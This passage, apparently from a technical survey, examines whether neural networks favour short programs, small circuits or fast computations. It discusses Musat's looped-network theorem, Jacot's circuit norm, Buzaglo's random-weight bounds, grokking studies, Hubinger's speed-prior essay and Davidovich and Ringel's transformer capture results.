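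The theorem doesn't apply to an ordinary network with a fixed number of layers. (For one common type of ordinary network, Arthur Jacot has related the weight norm to circuit size instead.) Musat also leaves looped networks with limited time or memory to future work, and any looped network in actual use has both limits.

Suppose that training minimises the number of bits needed to correct the network's predictions plus λ times the norm. Musat proves that the best possible solution then compresses the data about as well as the best hypothesis under a prior proportional to 2^(−K), provided that λ is close to δ^(−p) times the logarithm of the total code length that this hypothesis achieves. The engineer would therefore have to estimate how complex the answer is before finding it. The estimate can be rough because λ depends on the logarithm, so doubling a code length of a million bits changes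 λ by only 5%. A greater difficulty is that the result concerns global optima, and Musat doesn't analyse whether gradient descent gets near them. No training method could find the optimum in every case, because that would give an estimate of K that no algorithm can compute.

The theorem also does not carry over to random weights, where the Oxford group found its evidence. Musat considered ever larger looped networks with independently drawn weights. If the average number of non-zero weights grows without limit, the probability of a norm below any fixed bound falls to zero. If the average settles at a finite value, almost all of the networks never output anything, whatever the input, presumably because a few scattered weights seldom form a working path.

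Musat calls this negative result partial. A network with a large norm can still compute a simple function, so random looped networks might favour short programs despite their large norms. Their prior over functions remains unknown. A prior that falls exponentially with the minimum norm can't be used in its place, because the values it assigns to functions add up to infinity. Each function of complexity K would get a value of about β^(−K/log₂ K) for some β, and for any β the number of such functions grows faster with K than their values shrink.

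Shaw and colleagues build the preference into the training objective in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2026). According to Musat, they construct codes for transformers whose lengths are asymptotically optimal, with a prior over weights that depends on the algorithmic complexity of the function the weights compute. They also propose an objective that could help search for transformers of low complexity. Engineers could add this bias to training, whereas Musat argues that ordinary weight decay already has one at its optimum.

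### Whether generalisation needs universal induction

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) make a more general argument for description length in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. They start from the no-free-lunch theorems, which imply that any successful learner must have a good inductive bias, and ask where that bias could come from.

In classical learning theory, a learner should choose from a small class of functions, but many classes are equally small. In one example, inputs and outputs are whole numbers from 0 to 18, with arithmetic that wraps around at 19, and the learner sees that 4, 8 and 11 each map to themselves. The straight lines a₁x + a₀ form a class of 361 functions, including f(x) = x, which fits all three points. The cubics x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀ also form a class of 361, and one fits the same points but maps 0 to 9. Class size therefore gives no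 reason to prefer the lines.

Experience can't supply the reason either. If a learner favours the kinds of function that solved its earlier problems, it is predicting the next function from previous ones, and the no-free-lunch theorem applies to that prediction too. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with evolution, where selection helps only if the initial population was already biased. In their example, every possible function is equally common in a population of creatures, and each day those that answer a test wrongly die. After three days the survivors have a perfect record, but on the fourth day they do no better than chance.

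Solomonoff's prior is a candidate for this initial bias, but it depends on the language in which one writes programs. Ebtekar and colleagues therefore replace simplicity with accessibility from an information vantage point, meaning everything that the learner or its designer already has. The text of *Hamlet* takes many pages to write out, but someone with an internet connection can fetch it with a one-line command. They represent the vantage point by a string q that programs can consult, and define

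M^q(x) = the probability that a random program with access to q produces an output that begins with x

They then compare this ideal with any other predictor p. If loss is the number of bits that a predictor needs to encode the data x,

loss of M^q − loss of p ≤ MI^q(p : x) + constant

The term on the right is the number of bits that p's code would save someone who already has q when describing x. A predictor that beats M^q by 1,000 bits must therefore contain about 1,000 bits of information about the data that are not in q, as it would if someone had copied test answers into it. They also prove that no short program can create such information, even if it uses random numbers.

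This is a strong result about an ideal learner with unlimited computing time. Ebtekar and colleagues leave the trade-off between time and data to others. For real networks, the word "requires" in their title is stronger than the theorem justifies, because a learner can fall far short of M^q and still generalise well if its narrower bias happens to suit the problems it meets.

They say little is known about networks themselves and call their evidence preliminary. They reject the popular explanation that networks work because they can approximate any function, since histograms can too. They cite a proof by Buzaglo and colleagues that random wide networks favour functions that narrow networks can compute, but say it is unclear whether this extends to all short programs and what it means for practical training. They also say it is unclear whether practical training minimises the norm in Jacot's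 theorem.

### Biases built in and biases learned

A preference for short programs can also come from the training data. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2024) ran random programs under a time limit and trained a neural network on the outputs. They wanted the network to approximate Solomonoff induction "in context", adapting its predictions to the sequence it is reading while its weights stay fixed.

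The network's architecture and training procedure bias which predictor it learns, and that predictor has its own bias about how a sequence will continue, learned from the outputs of random programs. The second bias can resemble Solomonoff's prior even if the first does not. Programs that exceed the time limit contribute nothing to the data, so a network that learned the data perfectly would follow a prior closer to time-limited description length than to K.

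Ebtekar and colleagues point out, however, that a network can fit the training sequences and still behave in any way on new ones, even if the training sequences came from Solomonoff's own prior. Success on new sequences must therefore depend partly on a bias that existed before training. They recommend studying that bias directly, but the experiment doesn't identify it. A built-in preference for small circuits might help a network generalise just as well as a preference for short programs would.

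### The choice of language

The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg doubts that it is meaningful to say a network approximates Solomonoff's learner. That learner's distinctive merit is that it eventually predicts every computable sequence. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) uses an argument that goes back to Hilary Putnam to show that no computable predictor can do the same. For any computable predictor, one can build a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. The sequence is computable, because a program can produce it by running the predictor, yet the predictor never learns it. Since every real network is computable, there is a computable sequence that each one fails to learn.

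Sterkenburg notes that any computable predictor counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's learner on some universal machine, because one can design the machine to run only that predictor within the time allowed. This weakens the reply that an approximation can come close without sharing the guarantee. Wan and Mei's argument relies on a similar freedom to choose the machine. More generally, any probability distribution P defines a code that uses about −log₂ P(x) bits for x, so every predictor favours short descriptions in some language.

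He applies this to the Oxford experiments. He accepts that a match between random networks and a popular compression algorithm is interesting and possibly significant, but sees no use in treating it as a stand-in for a universal preference for simplicity. He thinks researchers need to know which kinds of data this particular bias suits.

The objection defeats claims that don't specify the description language until the results are known. It is weaker against the Oxford measurements, which used a specific measure of complexity and could have found no relation. It also doesn't defeat Musat's theorem, because the choice of universal machine doesn't affect the ratio in the limit of large K. But because the theorem relies on that limit, it gives little guidance about any one function of modest complexity.

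Ebtekar and colleagues use their vantage point to answer the problem of language. The languages that a learner can use are part of q, so a program can switch to any of them by adding a short address. This rules out machines designed after the fact. Before a language model is trained, its final weights are not in q, so they count towards the length of any program that uses them. The answer is weaker after training, because Ebtekar and colleagues allow q to include a pretrained model's weights. From that vantage point, the model's own predictions are easy to describe, whatever bias produced them. Explaining why training produced those weights therefore requires a vantage point fixed before training begins.

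### Description length in singular learning theory

The architecture itself can serve as the language. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, deals with models in which many weight settings give the same function, as they do in neural networks. It measures how quickly the volume of weight space around a solution shrinks as one demands a closer match to the true distribution. For a small tolerance ε,

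V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1)

where c is a constant, λ is the learning coefficient (unrelated to the λ of weight decay) and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. If a model has d weights and moving in any direction raises the error with the square of the distance, the acceptable region is a ball of radius proportional to √ε. Its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2. If half the weights have no effect, λ falls to d/4. A low λ means that the weights need less precision.

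Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, turn this volume into a code. As in Marty and colleagues' calculation, the message consists of a model and then the data encoded with its help, but here the model costs fewer bits if it takes up more of the weight space. For n independent examples from a distribution that the network can represent exactly, the message exceeds the length achievable with the true distribution by

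R_n = λ log n − (m−1) log log n + O(1)

With a million examples and logarithms to base 2, each unit of λ adds about 20 bits.

This is a description length, but in a language determined by the architecture. Urdshals and colleagues say that a hypothesis counts as simple if it is simple according to the model's own implicit bias. The code measures in bits how much weight space each function occupies, much as the prior over functions does. It can't establish that functions occupying a large share of weight space have short programs in any language chosen independently of the network.

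The theory does bear on practical compression. Urdshals and colleagues estimated λ for language models from the Pythia family, with up to 6.9 billion weights, at many points in training. Models with a higher estimate were generally harder to compress without raising their error. When compression meant storing each weight with fewer bits, the relation was close to linear over much of training. Nobody knows the true λ of such large models, so the agreement also serves as a check on the estimates. However, λ and compressibility both describe how precisely one must store a given set of weights, not how long the shortest program for the function is.

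*Geometry of Program Synthesis* (2021) and *Programs as Singularities* (2025) apply the theory directly to programs. A program is normally a discrete string with no space around it in which to measure a volume, so both papers place the codes of Turing machines in a continuous space. The later paper does this by allowing noise in the machines. Each program then has a learning coefficient, λ, and two programs of the same length can differ in complexity. If a machine corrects errors as it runs, small disturbances to its code have less effect on its output, and *Programs as Singularities* derives upper limits on λ from this property. A simple way to correct errors is to run a calculation three times and take the majority answer, which triples the running time. A learner that favours a low λ may therefore favour a slower program over a faster one of about the same length.

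## The case for circuit size

In Musat's looped networks, a program can run for a trillion steps without extra weights. In most networks in use, however, each layer has its own weights and runs once per forward pass, so a network must store ten copies of a step to repeat it ten times. Long computations therefore need more weights than short ones, and a preference for using weights sparingly begins to resemble a preference for small circuits.

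### Repetition without shared weights

Suppose that a layer carries out one step of a calculation if 100 bits of its weights have the right values, and that its other weights don't matter. Randomly drawn weights will carry out the step with probability 2^(−100). If a function needs the same step ten times in a row, a looped network still needs only those 100 bits to be right, plus a few more to stop after ten passes. An ordinary network needs them to be right in ten separate layers, which happens with probability 2^(−1000). Weight decay also penalises the weights in all ten copies of the step.

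The ten layers still have low Kolmogorov complexity, because a program can describe one of them and add an instruction to repeat it. But under both random weights and weight decay, each copy counts as much as the original, as if the network's description were a list of parts with no loops. For a circuit, the length of such a list is close to the number of gates. Jacot (2026), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, notes that there are at most (3T²)^T circuits with T gates, since each gate is an AND, an OR or a NOT and takes its inputs from at most two of T places. Picking out one circuit therefore takes at most log₂(3T²) bits per gate, or about 21,500 bits for 1,000 gates. Jacot expects a learner that looks for small circuits to do roughly as well as one that looks for short programs, except on tasks where the running time is much longer than the program.

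The argument is weaker for transformers. A transformer uses the same weights at every position in a text, so it can carry out a step at a thousand positions with one set of weights, whereas a circuit would need a thousand copies of the step. A transformer needs extra weights only for steps that follow one another in successive layers.

### An ideal learner that prefers small circuits

Besides their circuit prior, Wyeth and Sturtivant analyse a simpler learner that predicts a truth table one entry at a time. At each step, it finds the smallest circuit that fits the entries so far and uses it to predict the next one.

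This learner makes few mistakes if the true function has a small circuit. Each mistake shows that no circuit of the current size fits the data, so the smallest fitting circuit grows by at least one gate. The total number of mistakes is therefore at most the circuit size of the true function. There is also a lower limit, because a circuit can absorb one exception in a table of n entries at a cost of at most 2 log₂ n gates. For a table of 128 entries whose smallest circuit has 28 gates, the learner makes between 2 and 28 mistakes. If the function comes from the circuit prior itself, which makes each size half as likely as the size one gate smaller, the chance of more than ten mistakes is at most 1 in 2,048, however long the table is. (These figures do not count cases where two equally small circuits disagree and the learner has to guess.)

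Finding the smallest circuit is hard. Computer scientists have studied the problem since the 1950s, and no known algorithm does much better than trying circuits one by one. If trained networks behave like this learner, something must make the search easier for them.

### Where small circuits form a convex set

Jacot's proposal is that the search becomes easier for functions of real numbers that are hard to approximate. A circuit of logic gates can compute such a function f only approximately, so he defines C(f, ε) as the number of gates in the smallest circuit whose average error is at most ε. He then asks how fast this number grows as the error shrinks:

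C(f, ε) ≤ c ε^(−γ)

Halving the error takes twice as many gates when γ = 1 and four times as many when γ = 2. Monte Carlo methods, which estimate an average from random samples, also need four times as many samples to halve their error, so Jacot calls γ > 2 the "Harder than Monte Carlo" regime.

He proves that in this regime the functions with small circuits form a convex set, up to a constant factor. If many functions each have a small circuit, their average has one that is larger by at most a constant factor, no matter how many functions there are. This is surprising because computing the average directly would take a separate circuit for each function. The proof instead splits each function into a crude approximation and a series of increasingly fine corrections, and samples from each level. The circuits for the crude approximations are small, so the proof can use many of them. The circuits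 for the finest corrections are large, but the corrections themselves are so small that a few samples are enough. When γ is above 2, these few large circuits make up most of the total size, and the average needs a circuit about as large as a single function does.

In a convex problem, a learner can reach the best solution through small improvements without getting stuck at one that is only locally best. If the problem of finding the smallest circuit is nearly convex for functions of this kind, a method like gradient descent might make progress on it.

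Real tasks seem to belong to this regime. Jacot proves that a learner with N examples can reach an error of about N^(−2/(2+γ)), ignoring logarithmic factors. In measurements on language models, the error fell as N^(−0.095). Jacot equates the two exponents and reports γ ≈ 18, although solving 2/(2+γ) = 0.095 gives about 19. With γ at 19, halving the error takes about 500,000 times as many gates. This is a rough estimate, because his formula is for squared error, which the language-model measurements did not use, and because he assumes that the models learn at exactly the rate in his bound. But the estimate would have to be far too high for the true γ to be below 2.

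### From networks to circuits and back

Circuits are discrete, so gradient descent cannot adjust them in small steps. It can adjust neural networks this way, and Jacot relates circuits to one type, residual networks (ResNets). Each layer of a ResNet adds its result to the signal it receives instead of replacing it, so a layer whose weights are all zero passes the signal on unchanged.

He measures the complexity of a ResNet by how many of its connections one can remove. In simplified form, the measure is

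R(θ) = Σ |θ_i| × ‖∂f_θ/∂θ_i‖

where the second factor is how strongly the output responds to a change in the weight θ_i. Suppose one deletes connections at random, keeps the influential ones more often, and enlarges the survivors to compensate. About R²/ε² connections are then enough to keep the error below ε. A network with R = 10 needs about 400 connections for an error of 0.5 and 10,000 for an error of 0.1, whether it started with a million weights or a billion. A network with few connections is easy to turn into a small circuit. (The full proof uses a more complicated version of R, because the simple version ignores how deletions interact.)

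Turning a circuit into a network is also straightforward. Jacot writes the two binary values as −1 and 1 and replaces AND with the smaller of two numbers, OR with the larger, and NOT with a change of sign. Each operation takes a few units. He then extends the result smoothly to the real numbers between the binary values.

The ResNet norm of a function describes how large R has to be as the approximation gets finer. It has an exponent ω that plays the same role as γ for circuits. Leaving out logarithmic factors, his two-sided bound amounts to this:

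- If f has circuits of size ε^(−ω), it has ResNets with R of about ε^(1−ω).
- If f has ResNets with R of about ε^(1−ω), it has circuits of size ε^(−2ω).

Since ε^(−2ω) is the square of ε^(−ω), minimising the ResNet norm yields a circuit whose size is at most about the square of the smallest possible size. If the smallest circuit has 1,000 gates, the learned one might have a million. Jacot suspects that the gap is this wide only for functions whose intermediate results are very irregular. For functions built from smooth steps, he derives a rate much closer to the best possible.

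The bound also requires that f does not change too abruptly. A function that jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold needs very few gates, but a ResNet with finite norm cannot represent it. The norm therefore measures a mixture of circuit size and smoothness.

A further complication is that the step from circuits to networks does not simply count gates. If the layers of a circuit contain n_1, …, n_L gates, Jacot's proof uses

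|C|_p = (n_1^p + … + n_L^p)^(1/p), with p = 2/3

for whichever arrangement into layers makes this smallest. With p = 1 it would be the ordinary number of gates. With p = 2/3, the cost of 1,000 gates depends on how they are arranged:

| Arrangement of 1,000 gates | Layer-weighted size |
|---|---|
| One layer of 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Ten layers of 100 | about 3,160 |
| A chain of 1,000 single gates | about 31,600 |

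For L equal layers, the cost is √L times the number of gates. (The paper prints a limit with the cube root of L, but its own formula gives the square root.) The factor of √L is only weak evidence that networks favour parallel computations over sequential ones, because Jacot thinks the exponent is probably an artefact of the proof or of how he defined R.

### Random networks and narrow teachers

Random weights also favour functions that small networks can compute, even if nothing minimises a norm. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, studied a wide network whose weights are redrawn at random until it fits the training data. The correct labels come from a "teacher", a network with the same number of layers but fewer units in each. They proved that the wide network will very probably have an error below ε once the number of examples exceeds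 about

−log p / ε

where p is the probability that a single random draw computes the same function as the teacher.

To estimate p, they count how many weights have to be right. Each weight takes one of Q values, including zero. The wide network matches the teacher if some of its units copy the teacher's units and give zero weight to signals from all the others. The weights leading into the surplus units can then be anything. If layer l has d_l units in the wide network and d*_l in the teacher, this gives

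−log p ≤ Σ_l (d*_l × d_(l−1) + d*_l) × log Q

A network with ten inputs, two hidden layers of 1,000 units and one output has 1,013,001 weights, including the constant that each unit adds. A teacher with two hidden layers of ten units has 231. The bound on the number of examples needed depends on only 11,121 of the wide network's weights, or about 1%. If each hidden unit also has a scale factor that can switch it off, as in some common designs, that number falls to 4,212.

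The Oxford group's upper limit on a function's probability allows simple functions to be rare. Buzaglo and colleagues prove a lower limit, which shows that a function that a small network can compute cannot be extremely rare under random weights. Their limit depends on the size of that network, which is much closer to circuit size than to program length. It gives no such guarantee for a function that has a short program but no small network. The small network, called the teacher, has as many layers as the wide network with random weights, so the result concerns width and provides little evidence about whether random weights favour shallow computations.

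Nobody knows how small the teacher could be for real data. Buzaglo and colleagues calculate that their bound would account for the 25% error of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, if a teacher with about 159,000 weights could label the ImageNet photographs. They could not check whether such a teacher exists, because a network that small is much harder to train directly.

### Networks as logical formulas

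For very small networks, the comparison with circuits can be exact. A formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF) joins terms with OR, and each term joins inputs or negated inputs with AND, as in (x₁ AND NOT x₂) OR x₃. A two-layer network can have the same structure, with a hidden unit for each term and an output unit for the OR. In *Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data*, Mingard, Seier and colleagues (2025) used an exact match between DNF formulas and two-layer networks with discrete weights.

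Mingard's (2025) doctoral thesis on the same networks, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, relates the length of a function's shortest DNF to the smallest weight norm the network needs. Random weights exponentially favour functions with short DNFs. The networks can learn these functions but not those whose shortest DNF is long. Weight decay acts as a penalty on the length of the formula, which strengthens the preference and improves generalisation considerably.

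Parity is a useful exception. It has a short program, and a circuit for seven bits needs only six gates that each compare two bits, but its shortest DNF has 64 terms of seven inputs each because it has to list every input with the right parity separately. Mingard treats parity as a special case that generalises badly. In these networks, then, the measure that matters is the size of the smallest circuit with the same two layers as the network, rather than program length or unrestricted circuit size.

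Training by gradient descent can also find compact formulas. In *On the inductive bias of neural networks for learning read-once DNFs*, Bronstein, Brutzkus and Globerson (2022) trained a restricted type of network on formulas in which each input appears at most once. The trained networks were compact, and their units matched the terms of the formula, although many networks without this structure also fitted the training data perfectly.

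### Grokking as a test

A network sometimes fits its training data early but starts to generalise only much later, a delay known as grokking. In the standard example, modular addition, the network is given two numbers from 0 to 112 and must output the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. It trains on some of the 12,769 possible pairs, and can either memorise the answers or learn the rule. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out the rule that a small transformer had learned. The transformer represents each number as an angle on a circle, adds the angles using trigonometric identities, and picks the answer whose angle fits best.

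Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explained the delay by the weight norm each solution needs. The network learns to memorise faster than it learns the rule, but memorising needs a larger norm with every extra example. The norm needed for the rule does not depend on the number of examples, so there is a critical dataset size at which both solutions need the same norm. Above that size, weight decay gradually moves the network from memorising to the rule.

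Experiments in the same paper confirmed predictions based on this explanation. When a network that had already learned the rule continued training on a dataset below the critical size, it went back to memorising. Near the critical size, some networks improved late but only partly. Changing the strength of weight decay did not change the critical size, which is expected if weight decay penalises both solutions in the same way.

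Circuit size gives the same ranking. A circuit that adds two seven-digit binary numbers and takes the remainder needs roughly a hundred gates. Memorising 3,000 answers as if they had no pattern takes about 6.8 bits each, or 20,500 bits in total, which by Jacot's count of possible circuits requires nearly 1,000 gates. But program length also gives this ranking, since the rule fits in a line of code and the list takes 20,500 bits. Grokking is therefore evidence that networks prefer smaller solutions, but it doesn't show whether the relevant size is in gates or in bits. Separating the two would require a task whose rule repeats the same step many times, so that its program is short but its circuit is large.

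Later work makes the role of the weight norm less clear. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) found in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* that networks without weight decay often fail to grok because of rounding errors. After fitting the data, they keep scaling up their outputs until the computer rounds the training signal to zero. When the researchers changed the output function to prevent this, the networks grokked without weight decay. Networks can therefore learn the rule without a penalty on the norm, although training may have some other bias with a similar effect.

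DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, instead tracked how far they could compress a network's weights. The compressed size rose while the network memorised and fell as it began to generalise. Networks trained without regularisation stayed complex and did not generalise. This is more direct evidence that the solution that generalises is simpler, but the drop in compressed size is again consistent with both views.

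### Whether training minimises the right norm

The main objection to the case for circuit size is that nobody has proved that ordinary training minimises R, the norm in Jacot's theorem. Weight decay reduces the sum of the squared weights, whereas R multiplies the size of each weight by its effect on the output, and the two can differ greatly. For deep fully connected networks, Jacot's earlier work relates the sum of squares to a kind of rank, roughly the number of dimensions through which the network passes information, but a function can have a low rank and still need a large circuit.

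The simplified version of R is differentiable, so engineers could add it to the training objective. The version in the proof is harder to use because it depends on the largest value each unit can take and on how sensitive the output is to each layer. Jacot hopes to find a measure that is easy to differentiate and related to circuit size by a similar bound.

Near-convexity does not guarantee that gradient descent will succeed. Jacot sketches an algorithm that builds a function by adding one simple circuit at a time, but the number of steps it takes can grow exponentially with the size of the largest circuit it has to add. He expects ResNets to have similar difficulty with large circuits, though they could also learn a large circuit if it is a sum of small ones that can be learned separately. His preliminary results suggest that barriers between solutions disappear as networks grow, and that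 networks learn roughly one small circuit at a time, with long plateaus in between.

Small circuits that work in sequence are harder to learn this way, because each takes the previous one's output as its input and is useless until training has found the earlier circuit. Jacot cites evidence that training can succeed when the intermediate results correlate with the final answer, so that a partly correct network already makes fewer errors. For parity, knowing the parity of the first few digits does not reduce errors until the network also accounts for the rest. There may therefore be small circuits that gradient descent cannot find in practice.

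Buzaglo and colleagues' result applies to networks drawn at random from those that fit the data, so it does not assume that training minimises anything. They prove that the share of these networks that generalise badly shrinks exponentially as the number of examples grows. Gradient descent would generalise badly only if it strongly favoured this small share, and they leave open when practical training methods do this.

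Even if training did minimise R, Jacot's bound would allow the learned circuit's size to be as large as the square of the minimum. This bound is too loose for safety arguments that depend on a learner finding the smallest circuit.

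## The case for speed, as a preference or as a fixed time limit

A machine that evaluates gates one at a time takes as many steps as there are gates, so a preference for small circuits is one kind of preference for speed. The claim that networks favour fast computations can mean three things. Networks might favour functions that need less total work, counted in gates or arithmetic operations. They might favour functions that need fewer serial steps, whatever the total work. Or they might have no preference for speed but be unable to compute anything that takes more computation than a forward pass allows.

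Total work and serial steps can differ widely. Finding the parity of 1,024 bits takes 1,023 gates that each compare two bits. In a chain, each gate waits for the one before it, so the circuit takes 1,023 steps. In a tree, where the gates work in rounds like a knockout tournament, the same number of gates takes ten steps. A preference for less total work would not favour either circuit, whereas a preference for fewer serial steps would strongly favour the tree.

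If a network never learns slow functions, it may be unable to compute them, or it may be able to compute them but favour others. Evidence of a preference for speed therefore has to come from functions that the network can compute within its time limit.

### How a learner that favours speed would generalise

In *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger examines how well learners that favour speed would generalise, to find out whether penalising computation could make AI systems more honest. He uses "speed prior" broadly, for penalties on circuit size or depth and for mixtures of program length and running time. Running time has to be combined with another measure to define a prior, because infinitely many programs finish within the same number of steps. Circuit size is enough by itself because there are only finitely many circuits of each size.

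If the penalty on time is strong enough, the best solution is a lookup table of the training data, which is useless on new inputs. A commenter on the essay replied that this depends on how one measures time. A table's circuit gets deeper by a couple of gates for each extra input digit, whereas a function that returns the last digit of its input needs no gates at all. A penalty on depth therefore favours the simple rule over the table. The reply was that realistic tasks need deeper circuits than a table does, so the penalty would still favour the table. The table does much worse under a penalty on circuit size, because a table covering every input doubles in size with each extra digit.

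Hubinger also expects a speed prior to favour programs with unrolled loops. A program that repeats a step until some condition holds must check the condition each time. Writing the step out as many times as the training data requires saves the checks, but the program then fails on any input that needs more repetitions. Ordinary networks fail in this way on long inputs, but this is weak evidence that they favour speed, because a network whose layers each have their own weights has no loop to unroll and would fail in the same way even without a preference for speed.

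His most detailed example is a box of bouncing spheres. Suppose that during training the spheres mostly collide with their close neighbours. A learner that favours short programs finds one rule for collisions between any two spheres, since restricting the rule to neighbours would make the program longer. A learner that favours speed checks only neighbours, because 1,000 spheres form 499,500 pairs but only about 5,000 neighbouring pairs if each sphere has ten neighbours. Its predictions fail once the spheres start to mix.

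Hubinger responds to his own example by arguing that a learner that prefers small circuits would still handle collisions at new positions within a neighbourhood, and would learn the full rule if the training data included enough mixing. The example also concerns total work much more than serial steps, because a circuit can check all the pairs at the same time. A penalty on depth therefore gives little reason to skip distant pairs.

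His only argument from experiments on networks rests on double descent. As a network gets larger, its error on new data often falls, rises to a peak, and then falls again. The peak comes at the interpolation threshold, the size at which the network can only just fit its training data. If larger networks count as slower, the fastest network that fits the data is the one at this threshold, where generalisation is worst.

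A commenter objected that these experiments vary the network's width but not its depth, so the speed hardly changes if the units within each layer run in parallel. Hubinger suggests using depth instead of size. He notes that networks perform about equally well across a wide range of width-to-depth ratios, so a heavy penalty on depth need not hurt performance.

Both the argument and the reply compare networks of different shapes, and the designer chooses the shape. Inductive bias concerns which function a given network learns, and a wide network can learn a function that needs only a few of its units. Buzaglo and colleagues' proof that random wide networks favour the functions of narrower ones is compatible with double descent. The peak in error in double descent is a reason not to choose the smallest network that can be trained to fit the data, but it does not show that large networks avoid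 small circuits.

Whether a preference for speed would help also depends on the data. Hubinger points out that the laws of quantum mechanics can be written briefly but take a great deal of computation to simulate, and physicists see no sign that nature uses a faster approximation. A learner that favours short programs should therefore do better at fundamental physics than one that favours fast programs. A preference for speed may suit data about living things better, because evolution selects for energy efficiency, and efficient computations tend to be fast. The human brain, for example, has a large memory but performs serial steps slowly.

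Because networks often generalise well, these arguments make it unlikely that they have a strong preference for less total work. The arguments don't rule out a mild one, or a preference for fewer serial steps.

### What it means to capture a task

*Algorithmic Task Capture, Computational Complexity, and Inductive Bias of Infinite Transformers* (Davidovich and Ringel, 2026) derives a limit on what transformers learn. It considers tasks with instances of every size T, such as finding the shortest path between two nodes in a network of T nodes. Instances of each size are drawn at random from a fixed distribution.

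A transformer captures such a task if, for every sufficiently small error rate δ, there are constants T₀, P₀ and C₀ for which this procedure works at every size T from T₀ upwards:

1. Train the transformer on P₀ examples of sizes up to T₀.
2. Train it further on C₀ log(T/T₀) examples of sizes up to T.
3. Test it on random instances of size T. It must answer more than a fraction 1 − δ of them correctly.

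If C₀ were 100 and the logarithm were base 2, moving from size 50 to size 100 would take 100 extra examples, and moving from 50 to 10,000 would take about 760. A transformer that had only fitted the small instances would need many more.

Davidovich and Ringel allow some extra training because allowing none seems too strict. A transformer's attention, the mechanism by which one position uses information from others, spreads more thinly as the input gets longer, so even a correct procedure may need small adjustments. But if the number of extra examples could grow as a power of T, the transformer might be learning the task from scratch at each size.

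### A ceiling for infinitely wide transformers

Their main theorem is that if an infinitely wide transformer captures a task, then an algorithm can solve almost all instances of that task in O(T^(3+ε)) steps, for any ε above zero. An infinitely wide transformer therefore cannot capture a task that needs more time than this. "Almost all" means that for every δ, some version of the algorithm is right on more than a fraction 1 − δ of large instances. Its running time can increase very steeply as δ shrinks, but for any fixed δ it grows no faster than T^(3+ε).

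A finite transformer is limited by the number of operations in its forward pass. Each position can draw on every other, so with fixed width and depth, a forward pass over T positions takes about T² operations. An infinitely wide transformer would use infinitely many operations and can express practically any function, so any limit on what it captures must come from how it learns.

The proof relies on the fact that, in the infinite limit, the trained network's output becomes a weighted sum over its training examples:

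f(X) = Σ α_i k(X, X_i)

Here k(X, X_i) measures how similar the new input X is to training example X_i, in a way that depends only on the network's architecture, and training sets the weights α_i. An ordinary computer can estimate each similarity by averaging over random samples, and each sample takes about T³ operations because it involves multiplying and factorising tables of T × T numbers. With m training examples and s samples, the total cost and the error are about

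cost ≈ m × s × T³ and error ≈ √(m/s)

Keeping the error fixed requires s to grow in proportion to m, so the cost grows as m²T³. By the definition of capture, m grows only as the logarithm of T, so the cost grows more slowly than T^(3+ε) for any ε > 0. This ceiling depends on how few extra examples the definition allows. If their number could grow as T^κ, the same proof would give a ceiling of about T^(3+2κ).

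This version applies to the lazy regime, in which the network's internal features hardly change during training. If we also assume that a finite network of width N differs from the infinite one by about m^γ/N for some constant γ, the ceiling falls to O(T^(2+ε)) and also covers the rich regime, in which the features do change. The width then has to grow only as a power of log T, and an ordinary forward pass of about T² operations can replace the sampling. Davidovich and Ringel prove a bound of this kind for one form of noisy training in the lazy regime, but they say that nobody has fully explored how well the assumption holds for instances much larger than those in training.

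They describe the result as an inductive bias against procedures that need more computation. The theorem itself gives only an upper bound, and under it a task that needs T steps is no more favoured than one that needs T². It also measures computation in total operations, so it sets no separate limit on serial steps.

### Captured and missed tasks

Davidovich and Ringel also trained finite transformers on six tasks. In the induction task, a marker symbol appears once in the first half of a sequence and again at the end, and the network must output the symbol that followed the marker's first appearance. In the string task, the network must determine whether a sequence contains a given three-letter pattern. In the shortest-path task, it must give the length of the shortest route between two nodes, and in the minimum-cut task, it must give the smallest number of links whose removal would separate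 them. In the grammar task, it must determine whether a string obeys a set of nested rules, like those that define well-formed expressions in a programming language.

| Task | Steps a known method needs | Layers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | about T | 2 | captured |
| Sorting | at most about T log T | 2 | captured |
| Three-letter string | about T | 3 | captured on average |
| Shortest path | about T log T | 4 and 40 | not captured |
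| Minimum cut | about T² log T | 4 and 40 | not captured |
| Grammar | about T³ | 12 | not captured |

(Their appendix lists four layers for both of the shortest-path networks, but the main text describes the deeper one as having 40.)

The induction networks started at length 50 and went up to 10,000, and the number of extra examples grew roughly as the logarithm of the length. For string matching, the average over five runs fitted a logarithm, but individual runs often changed slope. Such experiments can support a claim of capture but can't prove it, since the definition covers every size.

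The theory predicts only one of the three failures. The standard method for recognising strings from a grammar takes about T³ steps. This is above the lower ceiling but not the higher one, so the prediction requires the added assumption. The prediction also requires that no faster method works on most of the strings in the experiment, which Davidovich and Ringel do not prove.

Shortest path and minimum cut fall within both ceilings, so the theory doesn't explain why the transformers failed to capture them. Total work also seems a poor explanation for the failure on shortest path, which takes hardly more work than sorting. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the researchers trained on the whole range of sizes for these two tasks but increased the sizes step by step for the other four.

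The number of serial steps may be part of the explanation. The usual method for shortest path moves outwards from the starting node one link per round, so it takes as many rounds as the path has links. A parallel method doubles the length of the paths it covers in each round, so it needs ten rounds for a path of 1,024 links, but each round takes about T³ operations. The usual method therefore uses fewer operations but many serial steps, while the parallel method exceeds the lower ceiling on total operations. Sorting avoids this trade-off because the network writes the list one item at a time and can find each item by comparing the remaining ones in parallel.

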